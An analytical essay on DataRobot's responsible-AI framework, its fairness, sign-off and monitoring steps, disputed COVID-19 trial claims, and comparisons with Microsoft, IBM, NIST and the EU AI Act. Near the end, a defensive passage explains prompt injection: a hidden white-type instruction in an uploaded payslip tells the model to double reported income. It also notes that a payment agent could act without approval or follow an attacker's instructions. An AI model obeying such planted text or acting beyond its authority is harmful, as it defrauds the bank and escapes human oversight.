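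The team should do the first assessment before modeling, while it is still choosing its data. The assessment covers accuracy, fairness, privacy and security, as well as whether the employer will tell applicants about the filter and how they can question a rejection. The team should repeat the assessment when it evaluates the model, at launch and periodically after that.

Starting this early makes problems easier to fix. BigDATAwire's *Organizations Struggle with AI Bias* (2022) describes research by Harvard University and the consulting firm Accenture, which found that outdated job descriptions combined with automated hiring systems can keep qualified people out of work. If a job description demands a degree that nobody in the job uses, even an accurate filter will reject qualified applicants who lack it. The employer can easily fix the description at the start, but changes will be harder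 six months later, when the team has a finished model and a launch date.

Mahmoudian accepted that a company may need to delay an AI system. At a November 2021 conference covered by *Fortune*, she said that a company should understand who will be affected if the system makes mistakes. It can then judge whether the system is ready or whether to "hold back and collect better data" (Reilly, 2021, *Fighting bias in A.I. means acknowledging it exists*).

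### Rating hazards and testing

The team then rates each hazard by its severity and its likelihood. For the résumé filter, the ratings might look like this:

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants' personal details leak | High | Low | Remove addresses and birth dates before training |
| The filter rejects people with career breaks | Medium | High | Remove the feature and look for proxies |
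| The software can't read scanned résumés | Medium | Medium | Send unreadable files to a recruiter |
| New job titles appear that the filter doesn't recognize | Low | High | Monitor drift and retrain |

With 20,000 applicants a year, even a 1% chance of harming each one means about 200 people harmed annually. The team should therefore rate likelihood for the filter as a whole and consider how many people each hazard would affect.

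Testing includes the fairness metrics, some of which depend on outcomes the employer never sees for rejected applicants. One solution is to give recruiters a random sample of the rejected résumés without telling them the filter's decision. If the filter rejects 16,000 people and the recruiters would have interviewed 25 of a sample of 400, or 6.25%, that implies about 1,000 wrongful rejections in total. This check is inexpensive but rough, because the recruiters may have prejudices of their own.

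### Who signs?

The data scientists, the business owner, and the legal, model risk and IT teams all sign off on the model. (A model risk team checks models built by others in the company.) This partly fixes the framework's vagueness about accountability, because it establishes, before anything goes wrong, who approved the model.

A signature is useful only if it is clear what the person is vouching for. The data scientists can say that the data suited the purpose and that they reported the test results honestly. Lawyers can say that the filter complies with employment and privacy law, the model risk team that it has checked the data scientists' work, and IT that the system is secure and that someone can switch it off. The business owner can say that the filter is worth having despite the remaining risks. If the filter later turns out to reject older applicants, the company can ask whether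 the data scientists missed the problem, the lawyers misjudged it, or the owner knew about it and went ahead.

Problems can remain even when everyone signs honestly. The filter with the unnecessary degree requirement can predict past decisions accurately, pass the legal team's check on selection rates, run on secure servers, and save the business owner money, yet still turn away people who could do the job. The business owner is the best person to answer for the requirement but is also likely to gain most from an early launch, and nobody signs on behalf of the applicants.

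After launch, the company monitors the model for drift and slow predictions. The sign-offs should probably expire when the model's data or use changes substantially, since the people who signed approved the earlier data and use.

### The COVID-19 simulation

Mahmoudian's most prominent project was a simulation that DataRobot built in 2020 for the US Department of Health and Human Services. According to DataRobot, the federal government used it to identify affected communities down to the county level and to guide vaccine trials and testing.

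Vaccine trials need to recruit where infections are about to rise, because researchers learn whether a vaccine works by comparing how many vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers fall ill. A site set up after a surge begins may not be ready until the surge is over. Sally Embrey, who ran DataRobot's public health work, told Healthcare Digital's *DataRobot* that the company's models predicted surges eight to 12 weeks ahead. The predictions gave recruiters time to prepare and let them concentrate on areas with large minority populations.

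Mahmoudian worked on the fairness of the simulation, and her team wrote an impact statement for it. Eric Hargan, then the department's deputy secretary, called her work "instrumental in assuring that the simulation was unbiased and fair". He added that the impact statement "broke new ground in AI public policy" and was under consideration as a model for legislation. However, Hargan's department was the customer, and VentureBeat printed his remarks in an award profile. In them, he doesn't explain how anyone tested the simulation for fairness or what her team changed as a result.

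The first of DataRobot's two numerical claims, in the Government Transformation article, is that the model was 21% more accurate than the alternatives. DataRobot's *Five Ways AI Can Help States Solve Their Hardest Problems* instead reports that its forecasts had, on average, a 21% lower error rate than all other published competing models over six to eight weeks. A 21% lower error rate is not the same as 21% higher accuracy. If a rival's forecasts were off by 20%, DataRobot's would be off by 15.8%. Counting accuracy as 100% minus the error, that is a rise from 80% to 84.2%, an improvement of only about 5%.

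The second claim is that DataRobot found minorities poorly represented in the vaccine-trial data, and that their participation in later trials rose from 10% to 44%. The article doesn't name the trials. VentureBeat reported that Moderna used Mahmoudian's research. *Diversity and inclusion in clinical trials* (2023), by Moderna employees Hill, Montross and Ivarsson, reports that people of color made up 37% of participants in the company's main adult trial, 26% in its trial for teenagers and 48% in its trial for children.

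Hill and colleagues report that Moderna chose its original sites partly by predictive modeling of infections. They do not mention DataRobot, but forecasts like the company's may well have influenced the choice. Minority enrollment fell short at those sites. Reuters' *Moderna vaccine trial contractors fail to enroll enough minorities prompting slowdown* (2020) blamed private recruiters, while site investigators told Moderna that people distrusted the government and drug companies.

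Moderna then set up an advisory committee that reviewed enrollment every week, gave each site a dashboard comparing its volunteers with the local census, and added ten sites. Sixty of the trial's 99 sites also used a national volunteer registry, which more than 600,000 people joined, according to Fred Hutch's *Data-driven enrollment for COVID-19 vaccine clinical trials* (2025). In early September 2020, Moderna slowed the enrollment of white volunteers. An article on the Pulitzer Center's website reported that only 7% of new participants were white in the week of 21 September.

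That cap probably explains much of the late rise. DataRobot may have helped by choosing locations, but it can't reasonably take credit for the whole increase. No one appears to have independently checked either the 21% or the rise to 44%.

### The State of AI Bias survey

DataRobot also tried to measure how often bias harms companies that use AI. In 2021, it surveyed more than 350 technology managers and data scientists in the US and the UK who used AI or planned to. It announced the resulting State of AI Bias report, a collaboration with the World Economic Forum, in January 2022 (DataRobot, 2022).

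Of these organizations, 36% had experienced "challenges or direct business impact" from AI bias. Within that group, 62% had lost revenue, 61% had lost customers and 43% had lost employees. Press coverage emphasized the 62% that had lost revenue, but they were about 22% of the whole sample, or roughly 80 organizations. About 15% of the sample had lost employees.

Even 22% is high, and there are reasons to doubt it. A data scientist may not know why customers left. Respondents may also have meant different things by "bias". In TechNewsWorld's *More Than One in Three Firms Burned by AI Bias*, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a policy research group, defined it as a consistent error in an algorithm's accuracy, but said people sometimes use the word to mean discrimination. An algorithm that keeps recommending the wrong products is biased in Castro's sense and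 will lose a shop sales, even if it treats every group alike. DataRobot also sells tools for detecting bias, so it benefits if companies think bias is expensive.

Mahmoudian told VentureBeat that companies take ethics seriously because they fear losing customers and seeing their brand in a bad headline. But in the survey, only 6% of the affected organizations, about 2% of the sample, reported damage to their brand or a media backlash, which suggests that customers mostly leave without a scandal.

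DataRobot found that 77% of organizations already had an "AI bias or algorithm test" when they found bias, and presented this as a sign that organizations are struggling. But the 77% could refer to the whole sample or only to the organizations that found bias, and an "algorithm test" might be an ordinary accuracy check. Most importantly, the tests may have detected the bias, which would mean they worked.

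Judging whether testing helps would require comparing organizations with and without tests. If 77% of the unharmed organizations also had a test, having one made no visible difference. Even that comparison could mislead, because a company that never looks for bias will rarely report any.

In *The unintended consequences of AI done wrong*, Wright (2022) reported that 69% of the surveyed companies checked data quality to address bias, 51% trained employees and 47% monitored changes in their data over time. These measures match parts of Mahmoudian's procedure fairly well, but the figures don't show that any of them reduced harm.

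### Do governance programs change outcomes?

Wright also described a Deloitte survey from late 2021 that comes closer to showing the link. Organizations that strongly agreed that they followed defined processes for developing and running their models were three times as likely to achieve their goals and four times as likely to feel "extremely prepared" for AI risks. But organizations that feel prepared may not cause less harm, and well-run companies probably do better at governance and everything else.

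More recently, a practitioner writing for Dataversity, a data-management publication, piloted an impact-assessment checklist on two live systems, one that analyzed customer sentiment and one that helped with quality assurance. The checklist began with privacy, before any discussion of model design, and the team had to pass each stage before starting the next. The writer concluded that the checklist worked, but only after the team stopped assuming that the same governance would suit every system. This supports Mahmoudian's advice to choose the relevant dimensions, but it is weak evidence about outcomes because the checklist's designer was also judging it.

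Moderna's trials are a more informative case, even though they concerned recruitment rather than an AI model. The company planned for diversity from the start, using community outreach and choosing sites that could recruit a varied group, but still fell short. Enrollment became more diverse after Moderna began measuring it daily and accepted a slower trial. For its trial in teenagers, the company set demographic objectives in advance and applied what it had learned, yet people of color made up only 26% of participants. An employer whose résumé filter fails its fairness test must also decide whether to accept a delay, and the business owner who has to approve the launch may have the most to lose by waiting.

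## How does it compare with other frameworks, and does it fit newer AI?

In its guide, DataRobot cited principles from Microsoft and IBM, a bill in Congress on algorithmic accountability, and the Canadian government's impact-assessment tool, and concluded that these had far more in common than not. It did not present its own 13 dimensions as a break with others' work.

Microsoft still has the six principles that the guide cites, and its *What is responsible AI?* briefly defines each. IBM has gone from five principles to four by making explanations part of transparency, and it now also lists three "impact dimensions". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and standards, later published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is meant for organizations of any size in any industry.

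| | DataRobot | Microsoft | IBM | NIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Performance, operations and ethics, in 13 dimensions | Fairness; reliability and safety; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; accountability | Transparency; fairness and human values; robustness; privacy; effects on human agency, society and the environment | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability; privacy; fairness |
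| Whose values | Those of the organization using the AI | Microsoft's, informed by human rights documents | IBM's | A federal agency's, after public consultation |
| Procedure | Classify, assess, test, sign off, monitor | A company standard, with reviews before release and monitoring after it | A company-wide program under a Responsible Technology Board | Govern, map, measure, manage |
| Who can enforce it | The organization itself | Microsoft, over its own work | IBM, over its own work | Nobody directly, because it is voluntary |

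NIST's four functions amount to setting policy (govern), identifying risks (map), assessing them (measure) and reducing them (manage). DataRobot's seven steps fit these functions fairly well. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), Microsoft has adopted NIST's functions outright and added a release stage at which reviewers check that a team has dealt with the risks.

The biggest practical difference, shown in the last row, is that Microsoft can stop its own teams from releasing a product, while DataRobot can only advise its customers. Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft carried out nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features before release, and supported more than 450 reviews of what it calls sensitive uses. A count of the launches that reviewers blocked or changed would be more informative.

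### What DataRobot includes and leaves out

The Microsoft, IBM and NIST frameworks don't treat speed or business rules as separate principles. DataRobot includes them because it also considers whether a company can rely on a model to do a job. A fraud model that returns a result after the payment has gone through can't do its job, however fair it is. The other three organizations are more concerned with how a model could harm other people.

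DataRobot's framework has no separate dimension for safety, inclusiveness or human oversight, though its procedures cover part of each. It addresses safety through robustness, humility rules and the top level of the AI Risk Framework, which includes decisions that could cause death. But a company can work through every dimension without having to ask whether the system could physically hurt someone, which NIST treats as a separate question.

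The gap on inclusiveness is wider. Bias testing compares groups of people in the data, whereas Microsoft also asks how a system could include "people of all abilities". If a blind customer can't complete a lender's online form, the lender has no application to score, and none of DataRobot's eight fairness metrics will detect the problem. A disability group invited to the impact assessment might catch it.

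DataRobot has no separate principle for human oversight, but it tells companies to let people override high-risk models, and a business rule can send large loans to a loan officer. Microsoft doesn't have a separate principle either, and deals with oversight under accountability. IBM comes closest to having one with human agency, and is the only one of the three companies to list environmental sustainability.

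### A mortgage in the US and the EU

DataRobot's risk levels depend mainly on the size of the possible loss. Suppose a bank uses a model to predict mortgage defaults. A borrower who owes $400,000 stops paying, and the bank recovers $280,000 by selling the house. The $120,000 loss puts the model in the middle level. If the house had sold for $40,000 more, the $80,000 loss would have put the model in the lowest level, unless the bank also counted the harm to people it wrongly refused mortgages.

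The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk according to a list of uses. Point 5(b) of the list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers assessing the creditworthiness of individuals ("natural persons"). A model that does this is high-risk whether the loan is for a house or a refrigerator. The law firm William Fry explains that the classification depends on the purpose the provider states in its instructions, technical documents and advertising. A broader system is high-risk if any of its functions is high-risk.

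A list is harder to manipulate than an estimate of losses, but it is cruder. A model that scores companies for business loans may fall outside point 5(b), even though a refusal could put 24 people out of work. DataRobot's thresholds would catch that case if the lender counted those people's losses. A bank could sensibly use both methods and apply the stricter result.

The Act's high-risk rules are not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for the uses in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028.

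### Mahmoudian on regulation

Mahmoudian supported regulation and had briefed dozens of congressional offices on it by 2021. She told VentureBeat that companies were trying to deal with bias but faced gray areas and had no standards to follow. She praised the EU's proposal for clarifying which uses are high-risk and what companies are expected to do in those cases, such as assessments and audits. She thought this would help companies understand the process and reduce their risk.

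The EU has since done the first of these much better than the second. It settled the list of high-risk uses in 2024, but the detailed technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. A bank can therefore know that its mortgage model is high-risk without knowing exactly what will satisfy the regulator.

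Mahmoudian also wanted legislation to be flexible. The notes for a later podcast, Regulating AI's *Educating Society on Responsible Use of AI with Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, list adaptable laws among the topics, along with the need for companies to tell people when they are using AI. Flexibility conflicts with the need for clear definitions, because a definition that officials can easily revise gives companies less certainty. The Act makes a reasonable compromise by putting a fixed list of uses in the law and technical detail in standards that can change more often, but this only works if the standards are written on time.

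### Whose values?

A company that measures its ethics against its own values can meet the standard easily if it has few values. DataRobot relies on the law and the impact assessment to address this. But legal requirements can weaken, as they may be doing for disparate impact in the US, and each company does its own impact assessment.

Microsoft and IBM also set their own standards, so the objection applies to them too. But Microsoft ties its principles to documents it did not write, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and commissioned human rights assessments of its AI in 2018 and 2024. Critics can cite these when they challenge Microsoft, but they have nothing similar to cite against a lender that refers only to "my values", unless it publishes those values.

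Outside standards have problems too. NIST wrote its framework with the help of public workshops and comments on two drafts. In July 2025, the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still describes the document as "being revised". A company that had adopted NIST's wording would now have to decide whether to change its values when the government does. DataRobot's approach would probably work best if the company wrote down its values before seeing any test results, published them, and let an outsider check the model against them.

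### Does the vendor gain?

DataRobot also benefits if customers define trust as something its software can supply. The company says it published recommendations "independent from the DataRobot platform itself" because everyone who builds or uses AI needs them. The content is largely independent of the platform. For example, a lender could calculate proportional parity, which requires only counting and division, in a spreadsheet or with AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source toolkit.

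The choice of dimensions is more open to suspicion. DataRobot says the framework shapes the product, but humility appeared publicly in a product first, since the company was selling Humble AI before the earliest dated statement of the three groups. Still, a vendor that wanted only to sell software would be unlikely to have included impact, which requires a company to talk to the people affected and may lead it to drop the project.

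Mahmoudian admitted to VentureBeat that industry uses "responsible AI" as a buzzword, but she gave companies the benefit of the doubt because they fear losing customers. That fear is a stronger motive for some of the framework's dimensions than for others. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them, but a rejected applicant rarely finds out that the model was wrong, so self-interest gives companies the least reason to prevent errors where applicants most need protection.

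Microsoft and IBM sell governance tools too. NIST doesn't, so a buyer has good reason to start with NIST's list and then use the vendors' guides for practical detail.

### Does DataRobot still use the three groups?

DataRobot's guide still sets out the three groups, but the company no longer organizes its governance product around them. At first it tried to extend the framework. The DataRobot data scientist who wrote the Government Transformation article restated the three groups and called generative AI perhaps the "most crucial addition" to them. DataRobot's *AI Governance*, the current product page, instead divides problems into four kinds of threat:

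- Privacy threats, such as leaks of personal data.
- Coherence threats, such as hallucinations (invented answers) and wandering off the topic.
- Malicious threats, including toxicity, disinformation and bias.
- Correctness threats, under which the page lists two measures of an answer's quality.

This is more useful for someone running a chatbot, but it puts bias in the wrong place, since most bias in lending involves no malice, and it drops impact. The page also advertises help with a long list of rules. The list includes SB-1047 as a California law, but the governor vetoed that bill in 2024.

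NIST and Microsoft extended their frameworks to cover new technology. NIST kept its four functions and published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Microsoft's rewritten standard has core requirements for every system and extra ones for particular cases, such as agents (systems that use other software to carry out multi-step tasks). DataRobot could have done the same with its 13 dimensions, most of which still make sense.

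### What carries over

Predictive models are still in use. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, issued a framework in November 2026 to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. The OCC's framework is mainly for generative AI and agents, and older kinds of model remain under the agency's existing principles for model risk (OCC, 2026). DataRobot's original framework is about as relevant to a bank's loan-scoring model as it was in 2021.

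Suppose the bank also launches a chatbot, built on another company's language model, to answer borrowers' questions. Privacy, security, compliance and speed still apply with little change, and so does the impact assessment. The operations group is based on the idea that the people and software around a model matter as much as the model, which applies even more strongly here. Microsoft now argues that evaluating one model at a time is less effective when a system combines several models with outside tools and data.

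Other dimensions keep their purpose but need new methods:

- *Data quality.* The bank can't inspect everything the language model learned from, but it can check the documents that the chatbot consults. An out-of-date rate sheet will produce wrong answers.
- *Accuracy.* Developers do train language models with a form of log loss, but it measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text, which is different from whether a statement is true.
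- *Humility.* A paragraph of advice has no score or table of inputs for DataRobot's triggers to check. The pairing of a trigger with an action survives in what DataRobot calls guards, which check a prompt or an answer and can intervene.
- *Fairness.* The platform's eight metrics need a yes-or-no outcome. The bank could send the chatbot pairs of questions that differ only in the customer's name and compare the answers. If the chatbot decides whom to refer to a loan officer, the referral rate is a yes-or-no outcome and proportional parity works again.
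- *Drift.* The population stability index needs bins, so the bank would have to sort questions by topic first.

The sign-offs also need rewriting. Under DataRobot's procedure, data scientists vouch for the training data, and nobody at the bank can honestly do that for a model it bought. They can vouch for the tests they ran. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 people about AI failures and attacks, and its list of future work includes clarifying who is responsible among developers, deployers and users. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new name for AI.)

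DataRobot wanted to build trust, but people may trust a fluent chatbot too much, a problem that hardly arises with a loan score. Microsoft found that nearly one in five health conversations with its Copilot assistant involved someone assessing their own symptoms, and the company's new policy on sensitive interactions requires techniques to prevent human-like behavior. None of the framework's 13 dimensions is about discouraging unwarranted trust.

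### What needs new tests

Invented answers are the most familiar problem. One of the two measures on DataRobot's product page is ROUGE-1, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the right answer is "your application was refused" and the chatbot writes "your application was approved", three of the four words match and the score is 0.75. The other measure, faithfulness, is better here because it concerns whether the source documents support the answer. But a chatbot can faithfully repeat last year's interest rate from an outdated document, so the bank needs to check the documents as well.

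The original framework did not cover prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read. A borrower might upload a payslip with an instruction in white type to report twice the income. The model can't reliably distinguish this from the bank's own instructions. DataRobot's *New AI governance solutions for trust, security, and compliance* describes automated tests for prompt injection, leaks of personal data, toxicity and bias. Customers can use these tests to compare models before choosing one. Microsoft uses a technique called spotlighting to help a model distinguish trusted from untrusted content. Neither the tests nor spotlighting is a complete defense, because attackers keep changing their methods. In November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents, which is open for comment until 18 December.

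Once the bank turns its chatbot into an agent that can change a payment date or move money, the agent could act without approval. Testing single answers is no longer enough, because an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 20-step task correctly only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. Microsoft therefore offers tests that check each step as well as the result, including whether the agent chose the right tool and kept to the task.

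The possible loss from an AI agent now depends heavily on what it has permission to do. OCC's framework suggests rating risk by the consequences of failure, how much authority the agent has and how much human oversight there is, rather than by how advanced the technology is. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. DataRobot's AI Risk Framework already considers consequences, but it would need to add authority and human oversight.

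For AI agents, business rules are one of the more useful dimensions of DataRobot's framework, though they looked out of place beside the principles of Microsoft and IBM. A company could easily adapt a rule that sends large loans to a loan officer into one that stops an agent from paying out more than $1,000 without approval. The limit should apply to the day's total, or the agent could make ten payments of $900. The software also has to enforce the rule, because an agent told to follow it may misread the instruction or follow an attacker's instead. DataRobot's current product is supposed to let a company define a policy once and apply it to every agent, whoever built it.

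Approval also takes time. An officer who has to review 300 requests in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, even without breaks, and will probably start clicking "yes" without reading carefully. The bank should test the officer too, by slipping in a few requests that anyone paying attention would refuse.
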